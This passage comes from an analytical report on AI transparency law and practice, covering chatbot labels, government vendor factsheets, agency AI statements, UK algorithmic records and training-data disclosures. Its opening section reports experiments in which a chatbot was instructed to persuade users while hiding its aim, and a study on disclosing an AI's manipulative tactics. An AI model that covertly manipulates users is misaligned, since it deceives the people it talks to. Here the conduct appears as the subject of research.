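The most direct test of Article 50's approach to chatbots took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty began. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked each of 1,500 British adults for their views on one of 60 policy issues. Each participant then exchanged at least two rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a particular position, supposedly on behalf of a campaign, and answered the same questions again. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It worked the same way for everyone, and only the notice on the survey page differed.

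| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label alone made no practical difference. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out a larger effect in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

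This probably explains much of the difference from the sales calls of 2019. A customer on the phone could mistake the chatbot for a human, so the notice corrected a false belief. Few people make that mistake with a chat window that produces polished paragraphs in seconds. Consumers therefore lose little from the exception for obvious cases in Article 50, and the duty matters most for voice agents and for chatbots that pass as people.

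Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods more harshly and favoured stronger penalties against it. They did not leave the chat early, but everyone had to complete two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused to start.

The result needs some caution because the researchers used a single model and chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade. They also disclosed several things at once, including the instruction to conceal the goal. Disclosing that instruction may have caused much of the effect, and no campaign would do so voluntarily. The effect could also weaken with repeated exposure.

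*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports similar results from a second experiment, in which people changed their beliefs less when an interface disclosed the manipulative tactics of the AI they were talking to. They rated the AI's good intentions 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 among people who saw no disclosure. After both groups learned the AI's real incentive, they trusted AI in general less than before. A company caught hiding a manipulative purpose may therefore also damage trust in honest services.

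Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU borrow from its rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, where they use personal data, to explain how they chose their audience. Such a rule would apply in addition to the AI label.

### The reward for staying silent

If honest disclosers lose trust, people who have a choice will tend to keep quiet. Suppose a designer loses a share *D* of a client's trust by admitting that she used AI, and a larger share *E* if the client finds out some other way. If the chance of being found out is *p*, silence is the better bet when

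*p* × *E* < *D*

With *D* at 20%, as in Schilke and Reimann's experiment, and a hypothetical *E* of 30%, she does better by hiding her use of AI as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. That chance is probably far lower for an ordinary logo or report. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty encourages concealment and falls on people who follow a disclosure rule, even when their work is just as good. As more of them stop disclosing, consumers learn less from voluntary notices, because they can no longer take a missing notice to mean that a person did the work.

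A common reply is that if everyone must disclose AI use, nobody can gain by hiding what others admit. Some evidence supports this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on Amazon reviews, describes earlier research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written content when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing. If almost everybody used AI and said so, the penalty might shrink.

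But a duty to disclose only identifies who uses AI, so a client can still compare the designer with one who draws everything by hand. Verdict also reports that Schilke and Reimann found the penalty even when disclosure was mandatory. The duty can remove the advantage of hiding AI use, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to remove the penalty for using AI. Perhaps it shouldn't, because some clients want to pay for human work and a notice lets them choose it.

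The advantage of hiding AI use disappears only if the authorities enforce the duty to disclose it. In the formula, a fine increases *E*, but it has little effect if *p* is close to zero. Inspectors can check a company's voice agent by calling it. An unlabelled article is harder to check, because Article 50 exempts text on matters of public interest that a human has reviewed, and an outsider cannot tell whether an editor read it closely, glanced at it or never opened it. The machine-readable marks could raise the chance of detection if they survive copying and editing.

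### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, attacked almost every kind of compulsory disclosure in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, including mortgage papers, online terms and medical consent forms. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, businesses have to present them well, and people have to read them, understand them and use them to make a better decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that these steps fail so often that disclosure rarely works. Many people lack the financial or medical knowledge to follow what they read, and most don't want to study a document before every purchase.

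They do not think shortening each document is enough. A complicated loan remains complicated, and even brief notices pile up because each lawmaker considers only the notice at hand, while consumers face all of them. They also object that disclosure rules are easy to pass and offend few people, so legislators can adopt one and leave a better remedy untried.

The first part of this critique does not apply to the AI notice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly everyone noticed and remembered the label, but it changed nothing because it contained no new information. Keeping notices short is therefore a good way to get them read, but a short notice can still disclose a fact of little use. A sentence about the chatbot's purpose might be just as short and far more useful.

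The timing of a disclosure also matters. The warning before the 2019 sales calls reached customers just as they were deciding whether to listen, and they needed no other information to hang up. The same fact on a company's privacy page would have reached hardly any of them. Article 50 rightly ties the notice to the first interaction. But as AI becomes part of most services, people may see the label dozens of times a day and ignore it as they do cookie banners. Regulators could limit this by applying the exception for obvious cases generously and reserving prominent notices for situations where people are likely to be mistaken.

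Intermediaries can help by reading disclosures on behalf of people who never will. Ben-Shahar and Schneider stress that most people want advice, not data. A consumer organisation can test ten companies' chatbots and publish a ranking, and a journalist can report that one of them gives false information about refunds. People cannot see the machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires, so they depend entirely on a browser, social network or newsroom to detect the marks and decide whether to show a label. But a platform that earns money from synthetic videos has little reason to draw attention to them, and a small consumer group may lack the money to test anything.

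### Facts for consumers and facts for experts

The experiments suggest that a fact is useful to consumers if it is new to them and affects a decision they are about to make. The fact should also make sense on its own. A chatbot's 4% error rate doesn't make sense on its own, because a customer would need to know how the company counted errors and how its competitors perform. The table applies these criteria to an imagined shopping chatbot.

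| Fact | Who can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The voice on the phone is a machine | The customer | Ask for a person, or end the call |
| The chatbot recommends products on which the shop earns more | The customer | Discount its advice and compare prices elsewhere |
| The shop does not consider itself bound by what the chatbot promises | The customer | Get the promise in writing before paying |
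| The chatbot answers 4% of refund questions wrongly | A consumer organisation | Repeat the test, compare shops and publish a rating |
| The chatbot makes more mistakes with customers who write in a second language | A researcher or equality body | Check the test and press for a correction |
| The full instructions that the shop gave the chatbot | A regulator | Compare them with what the shop tells customers |

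The second and last rows depend on each other. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they ran the chatbot themselves. A shop would describe its own chatbot's purpose, and might tell customers that the chatbot "helps you find the right product" while instructing it to push the most profitable one. The researchers therefore want statements of purpose to be binding and open to audit. Customers can act on such a statement within seconds but cannot check whether it is true.

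## Vendor factsheets and agency statements in government

A public agency that buys an AI system has to rely on the seller's description of it, but must answer to citizens for what the system does. Most AI in US government comes from private vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which two legal scholars sent public-records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about the algorithms they used, such as the training data and the inputs, so they could not have told citizens much about them.

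### Twenty-three questions for vendors

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, has grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations. It uses a form called the AI FactSheet to try to get information from vendors before an agency buys a system. The form has 23 open-ended questions on what the system does, how the vendor built and tested it, what data went into it and who oversees it.

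The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed factsheets. Vendors have to fill one in to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies. Vendors report on their own systems, and the coalition mainly checks that their answers are complete, not that they are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed factsheets in October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, and 3 means substantive disclosure.

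Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 factsheets got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top one. No vendor got the top score for performance, and 21 reported no results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a figure. The table shows some typical answers.

| Product | Vendor's answer | Score | What a city would still have to ask |
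|---|---|---|---|
| Software that detects objects in street images | Datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | Training data: 1 | What the images show, and where they come from |
| Chatbot for residents | Web pages that government customers had already published | Training data: 2 | Which governments, and how old the pages are |
| Writing assistant | A random, anonymised sample of text from users with free accounts | Training data: 3 | Whether those users write like city staff |
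| Chatbot for staff | "High accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback | Performance: 1 | The figure, and how the vendor obtained it |
| Chatbot for staff | Precision of 79.5%, with a target of 90% | Performance: 2 | Who wrote the test questions and who marked the answers |

Even a precise figure may be of little use without details of the test. One vendor reported 90% accuracy from internal testing. If that meant 45 right answers out of 50, chance alone would leave the true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 1,800 right out of 2,000, the range would narrow to about 89% to 91%. But even the larger test would be a poor guide if the vendor's staff wrote the questions and residents phrase theirs differently. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would have let a city compare two products on the same test.

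### A sales document and a safety check

The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors often treated the factsheet as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. That is reasonable, since the registry also works as a marketplace and a factsheet may be the first thing a customer reads. Some officials wanted the same kind of content. A finance specialist in a small city did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. Vendors therefore filled the performance section with figures such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A police chief or planning director would want to know how much time the product saves, but the figure doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

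Other officials wanted evidence for judging quality and risk. They asked about training data, harm to women and people of color, and whether a product would keep learning from the city's data. Most of the vendors also supported stricter evaluation. But using the form this way requires a vendor to describe its product's weaknesses in the same public document it uses to attract customers. Agencies that can't get the evidence often look instead for security certificates such as SOC 2, which cover an organisation's general practices, not a model's accuracy or bias.

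Both groups also hoped the factsheet would start a longer working relationship. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor that answered honestly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The vendor and the agency could then improve the system together.

### Why vendors wrote so little

Vendors gave two main reasons for not disclosing more. They feared that anything they wrote to a government could become public under freedom-of-information laws and reach competitors. One called its methods "our edge" and would not put them on the form. Many also did not have the information. A company that builds a chatbot on a model such as GPT-4 gets access to the model but not to its training data or licensing arrangements, so it cannot give this information to a city. Several people suggested adding standard answers to the form for the most widely used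 models.

These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A competitor might learn something from a vendor's prompts or its way of adapting a model, but it cannot copy a product from an error rate. A vendor that uses another company's model can still test its own chatbot on residents' questions. A more likely obstacle is that candid vendors lose sales when their rivals stay vague. The vendor that reported 79.5% may look worse in the registry than the one that claimed "high accuracy", although the figure is more useful. Some vendors may never have run a proper test, and readers cannot tell from their factsheets.

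Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a factsheet works best as the start of a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certificate on factsheets alone. They recommend adding independent audits, trial runs and a way for governments to share their experience of a product.

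This is sensible advice for an agency about to buy, but it puts everyone else at a disadvantage, because the better answers come out in meetings and emails between one vendor and one agency, while the public registry contains the less detailed ones. A large city can press for details and run a trial, but a town with no technical staff may have to rely on the registry. The coalition could narrow this gap by asking for a few specific numbers, such as how many cases a vendor tested and how many went wrong. The researchers suggest comparing open questions with the fixed impact ratio in New York's hiring law. They studied only vendors and agencies that had chosen to take part in the coalition, and vendors outside it may well disclose less.

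### Australia's statements for whole agencies

Australian federal agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, regardless of who built the tools. The requirement took effect in February 2025, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. The Digital Transformation Agency decides what the statements must contain. Defence and intelligence bodies are exempt.

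Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025. They found statements for 101 agencies and none for the other 72 (42%). Some of the 72 may have published statements that the search missed and that a citizen would probably have missed too, since ADM+S also found that many agencies do not make their statements easy to find.

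The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, compared with 4,379 for a sample of app privacy policies. They are just as hard to read. Pan and colleagues measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts the length of sentences and words into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The median statement has a reading grade of 14.2, equivalent to the second year of college. The average statement has 554 words in 29 sentences, or about 19 words per sentence, which is not especially long. Words must average about 1.9 syllables for sentences of that length to reach grade 14. At 1.5 syllables, the same sentences would suit a pupil in ninth or tenth grade. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from long words. Some are unavoidable ("artificial intelligence" has eight syllables), but agencies also write "utilise" for "use".

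Pan and colleagues then sorted the sentences by topic.

| Topic | Share of statements that cover it | Average number of passages per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with laws and policies | 100% | 8.2 |
| Monitoring | 92% | 3.6 |
| Type of use, such as workplace productivity | 91% | 3.4 |
| Area of use, such as service delivery | 80% | 2.8 |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% | 1.7 |
| Effects on the public | 74% | 1.6 |
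| What the agency means by AI | 41% | 0.7 |

Of all the passages they classified, 29% concern compliance and 6% concern effects on the public. The types and areas of use come from an official classification, so an agency can report that it uses AI for workplace productivity without describing any particular system.

### What an agency can leave out

The definition of AI determines which systems a statement covers. The Australian Taxation Office excludes analytics that follow fixed rules, because they do not "infer" their outputs as the OECD's definition requires. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could let a model learn rules from data, freeze those rules into ordinary software and no longer have to report it, even if the rules had inherited a bias from the data. Fixed rules written by people can also do great damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued false debts to welfare recipients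 after averaging their yearly income across fortnights, a calculation that needs no AI. The title of the statement from Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, covers automation as well as AI, which seems the better choice.

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people mostly describe what they do not do with AI. Services Australia, for example, writes that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision. This is a useful commitment, but such statements generally don't explain how staff review AI output or how often they reject it. Without the rejection rate, a reader can't tell whether staff check the output carefully or approve it routinely.

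Many agencies also depend on vendors or larger departments for the facts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, is among the most common tools in the statements, and agencies rely largely on Microsoft's safeguards for it. Smaller bodies often use a larger department's computer systems. The Department of the Senate, for instance, refers to the Department of Parliamentary Services, which supplies its technology. A reader who wants to know how the Senate department's staff use an AI tool, and how reliable it is, may have to read both departments' statements and then the vendor's documents. Even then, only the Senate department knows whether its staff use the tool to tidy up an email or to summarise a sensitive briefing.

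### A defence of the general statement

Pan and colleagues do not consider the regime a failure. They think the statements serve organisational accountability by showing who is responsible for AI in an agency, which rules apply and what limits the agency has set. Readers who expect technical detail need a different kind of document. The researchers also accept that such statements cannot replace checks on individual systems.

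The defence has some force, because a public commitment gives outsiders something to hold an agency to. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of the statements and compares them, a method researchers had already used on privacy policies. For example, Australia's information commissioner, who oversees privacy and freedom of information, had stated that the office did not use AI for any of its functions. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows that the office rewrote the statement in October 2026 and listed uses in public advice, case management and other work. The office also promised not to let AI make statutory decisions, but left the placeholder "XXXXX" where the date of the last update should be.

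A general statement gives outsiders few ways to check whether an agency has kept its promises. The Department of Home Affairs now names its SmartGate passport gates as the only AI that deals directly with the public, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. The department mentions its predictive models for cargo and security only in general terms, although a wrong prediction could matter more to the person or business affected than a faulty gate.

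Some agencies already keep more detailed records internally. Australia's financial regulator has a register that names an owner for each of its AI uses, and it has committed to reporting high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. Citizens would learn much more from even part of such a register than from another page on compliance, and publishing it would take less work than starting from nothing.

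### One record for each tool in the UK

The United Kingdom asks for a separate public record of each tool. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard dates from November 2021, and the government published the first six records after pilots in 2022, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. The standard covers "algorithmic tools", a wider term than AI. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Public Sector* that the standard is compulsory for government departments and for public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public.

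A record has two tiers, which Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* summarises as a plain-language part for the public and a detailed part for experts. The detailed part covers:

- the responsible team and any outside supplier, including its company number, its role and its access to data;
- the reasons for using the tool, the previous process and the alternatives that officials considered;
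- how the tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, what human review takes place and how people can appeal;
- the model's inputs, outputs, design and performance, and the data behind it;
- risks and impact assessments.

Another minister, Ian Murray (2025), told Parliament in the written answer *Public Sector* that suppliers must give departments enough information to fill in the record. This puts British officials in a stronger position than a US city with a voluntary form. But the government allows exemptions for commercial sensitivity, the same reason American vendors gave for leaving their methods off the factsheet.

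Departments published very few records for several years. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, counted only 33 by January 2025 in its report *Use of AI in Government* (2025). It concluded that too few departments were reporting and that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. It asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to report within six months on departments' compliance. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, had admitted to the committee that there was "more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*.

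Murray gave the number of published records as "over 36" in late November 2025. It was 125 in spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and the article reports that it kept this promise. The deadline seems to have had more effect than the original requirement, which the government announced in February 2024.

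Coverage is still uneven. The promise did not extend to the public bodies attached to departments. Outside central government, publication is mostly voluntary, according to the official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The register's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations in June 2026, including only nine councils and two entries for police forces. As with New York's hiring law, outsiders can count the disclosures but cannot tell how many tools should have one.

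Journalists read the records. For example, PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) drew on a new record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), *Urgent Journal Messages*. The record describes a model that looks for signs of a risk of harm in messages from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, so that staff can answer urgent ones sooner. The model handles two million messages a month. An agency-wide statement could have left out these details and mentioned only improved service delivery.

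### What a benefit claimant can learn from one record

DWP was once much less open about another Universal Credit model, which estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, when a member of Parliament asked about trials of such algorithms, the department answered that it had no plans to publish details. In December 2025 it published a record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The table matches questions a claimant might have with information from the record.

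| Claimant's question | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| Does software assess my request? | Yes, before payment |
| Who decides if the model flags me? | A DWP employee, who does not see the model's rating |
| Will a flag delay my money? | If the employee approves the request, by a median of one day compared with automatic approval |
| Can I challenge a refusal? | Yes, through an ordinary appeal, and I can also apply for another advance |
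| Which facts about me count? | "Claim characteristics", with no list |
| How many people does the model assess? | Withheld |
| How often does it flag honest people? | No figure |
| Does it treat some groups worse? | "Minimal concerns", with a link to a separate assessment |

The first four answers are clear and useful to someone waiting for money. It is also reassuring that DWP sends its staff both flagged requests and a control group without telling them which ones the model chose. Unlike Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, this lets staff judge each request independently of the model, which makes the comparison fairer.

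DWP uses that comparison for its main claim, that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. The claim gives a ratio without either of the rates behind it:

ratio = share of flagged requests judged fraudulent ÷ share of control requests judged fraudulent

A ratio of 3 is compatible with very different experiences for claimants, as these invented rates show.

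| Control requests judged fraudulent | Flagged requests judged fraudulent | Honest people among every 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 94 |
| 10% | 30% | 70 |
| 25% | 75% | 25 |

The only clue in the record is DWP's estimate that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024/25, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of control requests were fraudulent, more than three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest. The true share of honest people could be lower, because the estimate counts money rather than requests and leaves out fraud that the checks had already stopped. DWP could settle the question by publishing one more figure.

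DWP withheld 17 of the record's 51 fields under the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. These include the model's name, version and design, and eight of the nine fields on the data used to develop it. Withholding the exact inputs is understandable, since a fraudster could use them to avoid being flagged. It is harder to see how a fraudster could use the number of past cases in the training data, or an account of how well those cases represent today's claimants.

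The record is also unclear about whether a human makes every payment decision. In one field DWP writes that a human makes all of them, but in another it compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if the first refers just to requests that staff receive for review. A claimant whom the model does not flag may get quick approval without any human decision.

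The record gives only the department's conclusion on unequal treatment. In the separate fairness assessment, DWP weighed its statistical results, the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to payments, and decided that it was reasonable to keep using the model. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch calls the same model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and says it profiled around one million people in a year. Both sides could accept the same figures and still disagree, because the department asks whether the benefits justify any disparities, while the campaigners object to the disparities themselves. To form her own view, a claimant needs the figures for each group, which are in a statistical report outside the record.

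## Training data and other facts about general-purpose models

General-purpose models, also called foundation models, can perform many tasks and underlie many products. Vendors that sell chatbots to American cities, for example, often build them on another firm's model. If the developer withholds a fact about the model, every company that builds on it lacks that fact too. For years developers disclosed only what they chose to. The EU has required them to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, and California has since January 2026.

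### What developers disclose by choice

Researchers based mainly at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have scored developers' disclosures since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of their index, which has 100 one-point indicators in three groups.

| Group | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | What are the five largest sources of licensed data? |
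| The model itself | 30 | Does the developer measure how far the training data overlaps with the test questions? |
| Use and effects | 36 | What are the five largest government contracts for the model? |

The researchers define in advance what counts as a sufficient answer. They then ask each company for a report that covers all the indicators, score it, and let the company clarify its practices or disclose more. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. For six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves. They searched with the help of an AI agent and checked each item it found.

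The 13 companies averaged just under 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a good one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

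Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. This makes published test results harder to interpret, because a model trained on the questions may be reproducing memorized answers.

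### Why the average fell from 58

The average in the 2024 edition was 58, so the 2025 result looks like a sharp retreat. Part of the fall comes from a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives the scores of four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. These add up to 86. Without them, the average of the other nine companies would have been

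(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point fall. The rest has several causes that are hard to separate. Five companies from the 2024 edition were no longer in the index. The researchers also replaced many indicators and made others harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have lost points.

The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. These reports matter because companies used them in 2024 to publish new information, covering 16.6 indicators on average. Mistral and Anthropic both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, while Anthropic's fell by only five.

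Some of the drop in scores reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, while IBM and Writer gained even though the indicators were harder. As of July 2026, the project's website still presented the December 2025 edition as its latest.

The index measures how much developers disclose, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or lawful. A careful developer that discloses little could easily score below a reckless one that discloses more. A developer earns a point for naming its largest public datasets, whether they contain public-domain novels or pirated ones, and another for publishing the results of risk tests, even if the model did badly. Every indicator has the same weight, so a list of the main distribution channels counts as much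 as an evaluation of the model's risks.

### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a system for public use in California, regardless of company size, and covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts a few uses, such as flying aircraft and national defence.

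The summary must cover 12 topics. Jacqui Irwin, the state assembly member behind the bill, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. The table lists some of the topics with OpenAI's answers. A token is a word, part of a word, or a similarly small unit of an image or sound.

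| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Copyright and other protection | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
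| Dates | Collection began in about 2018 and continues; first use in 2021 |

Irwin's consumer could not use this statement to compare two of OpenAI's own models, let alone OpenAI with a competitor. xAI's statement also names only broad categories of data, such as public internet data and material from third parties. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, in the newsletter Model Republic, argues that Anthropic's statement obviously violates the spirit of the law. Its writer is fairly sympathetic to AI companies on copyright and also blames the law, which he thinks demands precision about unimportant facts such as dates.

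The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), expected other developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition. It would then have to persuade a court that a summary was too vague, even though AB 2013 calls for a "high-level" one.

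### xAI's lawsuit and the trade-secret objection

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague to follow. It also argues that making it publish trade secrets amounts to taking its property. In the company's words, AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models.

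In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI could sue, since the state would not rule out acting against it, but found the company's property claim too abstract. On free speech, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

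xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

The trade-secret objection is plausible for some facts about training data but not others. If a developer discovers that an obscure archive of repair manuals makes its model much better at fixing machines, naming the archive would let competitors use it too. The proportions in which it mixes its sources may be just as valuable. But a competitor gains nothing from learning that a dataset contains personal information, or that a developer used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, accepts that developers have legitimate secrets but argues that these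 should not serve as a "blanket justification" for withholding everything about training data.

xAI's own statement also weakens its case. If such a general description satisfies the law, it is hard to see which secret the company has lost. If the state can demand more, the objection becomes more serious, because neither xAI nor anyone else knows how much more. Judge Forrest's question therefore concerns a real flaw in the law. A legislature could fix it by listing exactly which facts a developer must publish, and then a court could consider whether any of them is a secret.

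In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers who filed a brief in support of California, compare the required summary to an ingredient label. They warn that a victory for xAI would help companies challenge other disclosure laws, including those on catastrophic risk. The current statements are less specific than ingredient labels, however. OpenAI's is as general as a food label that lists only plant products, animal products and additives.

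### Three documents for three recipients in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare separate documents for regulators, business customers and the public. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules.

| Document | Recipient | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | How the developer designed, trained and tested the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used |
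| Information for companies that build on the model | Developers of AI systems that use it | What the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | The main sources of training data, by category |

A business that wants to sell a chatbot to a European city could use the information for companies to give the city at least a general account of the model's data. The AI Office can ask for far more through the technical documentation than any outsider can see. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from both documents unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

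The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duties began. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

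### The template, as OpenAI filled it in

Developers must use the Commission's template for the summary, which has one section on the model and the amount of data, one on six kinds of sources, and one on how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day before the model went on sale in the EU.

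| Field in the template | OpenAI's entry |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl |
| Commercial licences from copyright holders | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", with a note on broad partnerships |
| Private datasets from third parties | "Yes", with no names |
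| The company's own crawler | GPTBot |
| Most relevant domain names crawled | Categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and document-sharing services |
| User data | Conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from unnamed specialised models |
| Copyright opt-outs | GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone |
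| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers |

This disclosure is far more informative than OpenAI's California statement because it covers a specific model and names the crawler, which lets website owners act on it. But the highest range for text has no upper limit, so a developer ticks the same box for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for one trained on 100 trillion.

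The entry on domain names is the most obvious gap. According to PYMNTS, developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of data. OpenAI lists none. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the websites it crawled. The lab also found that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl periodically releases a new collection of pages, so a reader needs the version to know which pages the developer could have used.

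OpenAI's dates are also puzzling. In its EU summary, it says its crawled data covers about March 2013 to May 2026, starting more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015. In its California disclosure, it says it began collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI may have included pages from someone else's older crawl, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

### Grading the summaries

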